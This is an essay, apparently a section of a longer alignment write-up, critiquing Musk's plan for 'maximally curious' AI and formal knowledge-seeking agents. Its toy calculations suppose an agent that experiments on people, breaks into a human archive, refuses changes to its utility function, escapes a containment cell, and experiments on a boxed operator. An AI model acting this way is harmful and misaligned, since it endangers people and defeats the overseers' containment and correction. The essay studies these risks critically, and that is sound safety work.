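Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safety measure. According to Fortune (2023), he said in July 2023 that his new company, xAI, would train its models to be "maximally curious", and predicted that such an AI would be "pro-humanity". His reason, quoted in another Fortune article (2023), was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids together were probably less interesting.

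He later shifted the argument's emphasis from what people are like now to what will happen to them. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that anyone trying to understand the universe would want to know "where will humanity go?", and that such an AI would therefore care about carrying humanity into the future. The AI could observe that future only if people survived.

An AI that finds people interesting may still harm them. The Fortune article recalls the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer has destroyed humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. In *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander replied to Musk that biologists find fruit flies fascinating, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. He argued that even an AI curious about flourishing people would eventually learn all it could from them and turn to something else.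 Dissecting some people and simulating the rest might also be a more efficient way to study society than leaving it intact.

We can test both sides of this dispute with the information seeker's utility function. Suppose that watching people live undisturbed yields 1 bit per cycle for as long as they exist. The agent could instead run destructive experiments on them, which yield 5 bits per cycle for ten cycles and leave nobody alive. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching is worth 10 bits and experimenting about 33, so the agent experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching is worth 100 bits and experimenting about 48, so it leaves people alone. Musk's later argument can therefore succeed for a patient agent, provided that human history never stops being informative.

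If that history holds only 40 bits, the patient agent's best plan changes to watching for 40 cycles, until it has nothing left to learn that way, and then beginning the experiments. This plan is worth about 65 bits. The example illustrates Alexander's second objection, which applies to any agent that expects to exhaust what undisturbed people can teach it. An agent with the universal prior may never be sure that it has learned everything it can by watching, but it would still start experimenting once it expected to learn more from experiments than from further watching.

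These calculations also compare people, as a source of information, only with experiments on people. Musk's comparison with planets is not obviously correct for an information seeker. Suppose a plain on Mars is covered with black and white stones, and the agent treats every possible arrangement as a separate hypothesis. Each look at eight new stones then yields 8 bits, while a look at people whose behaviour it can partly predict may yield less. As with the noisy screen, the stones yield nothing if the agent's model treats their colours as random. What such an agent finds interesting depends on its model class and may be very different from what Musk finds interesting.

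The agent's utility function does not include suffering, so the agent would choose a cruel experiment that yields 1.01 bits over a harmless one that yields 1 bit. It has a reason to avoid destroying anything it hasn't studied yet, but loses that reason once it has a copy or can predict everything the original would do.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* objects to an earlier step in Musk's plan. Curiosity is one way to make a mind investigate the unknown, but a mind can also calculate how useful information is likely to be and investigate only when that justifies the effort. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence would probably work in this second way, and that even if it began with a drive to explore, it might replace that drive with the calculation. This is a problem for anyone who trains a system and hopes it will stay curious, but not for a formal knowledge seeker that scores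 the future by its present utility function. Such an agent would expect to learn less after the replacement, so it would refuse the change.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi suggests that Musk, judging by his recent remarks, no longer seems very concerned about whether people survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If Zvi is right, Musk would see curiosity more as a value to spread through the universe than as a way to protect people.

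### An agent without a teacher

Orseau presented the knowledge seeker's independence from a teacher as an advantage. But an agent that aims to explore its world entirely won't exempt any laboratory, archive or person from study, and nobody can redirect it by changing its rewards. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he added that knowledge-seeking unites two kinds of rationality, believing well and acting effectively. These can conflict for an ordinary agent when a true belief isn't worth the time or resources needed to acquire it. A knowledge seeker's only reason to pass up a true belief is that it could learn more elsewhere.

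People could still try to bargain with a knowledge-seeking agent by offering it knowledge. Suppose they own an archive that holds 100 bits, and they release 1 bit per cycle as long as the agent behaves well. With a discount of 0.9, this is worth 10 bits to the agent. If a failed break-in would leave it with nothing, the agent would try to break in and read everything at once whenever its chance of success was above 10 per cent. A faster release would make good behaviour more attractive but would also exhaust the archive sooner.

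Orseau claims that a knowledge-seeking agent cannot fake knowledge, but he does not claim that it would be safe for the people around it, and safety does not follow. Orseau and colleagues also proved that an information seeker avoids inescapable traps. That result concerns only the agent's own access to information, so the traps it avoids could include a cell that people built to contain it.

The agent's resistance to self-delusion makes it harder to contain in one respect. A reward maximiser with a secure delusion box could stay idle and collect fake reward, but a knowledge seeker would go back to studying the real world with all the equipment it could get.

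*Intelligence and Unambitiousness* describes a way to remove the incentive for power instead of satisfying it. Its agent, BoMAI, shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave, so BoMAI can't affect the outside world until it has received all of that reward. Controlling the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it maximizes. The guarantee holds only in the long run, once BoMAI has learned how its situation works, and it relies on an assumption about BoMAI's world models that the paper tests empirically.

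A designer could restrict an information seeker in the same way, by counting only what it learns before the door opens. Nobody appears to have proved that this would work. The agent would have no use for a power station outside the room, but it might still experiment on the operator, who would probably be the best source of information inside.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would seek knowledge without taking actions in the world. It would form theories to explain observations and answer questions about them, while keeping track of its own uncertainty. This design is closer to Solomonoff's predictor than the knowledge seeker is. If a system doesn't choose its own experiments, more telescopes and electricity don't help it carry out any plan, but people have to decide what is worth observing.
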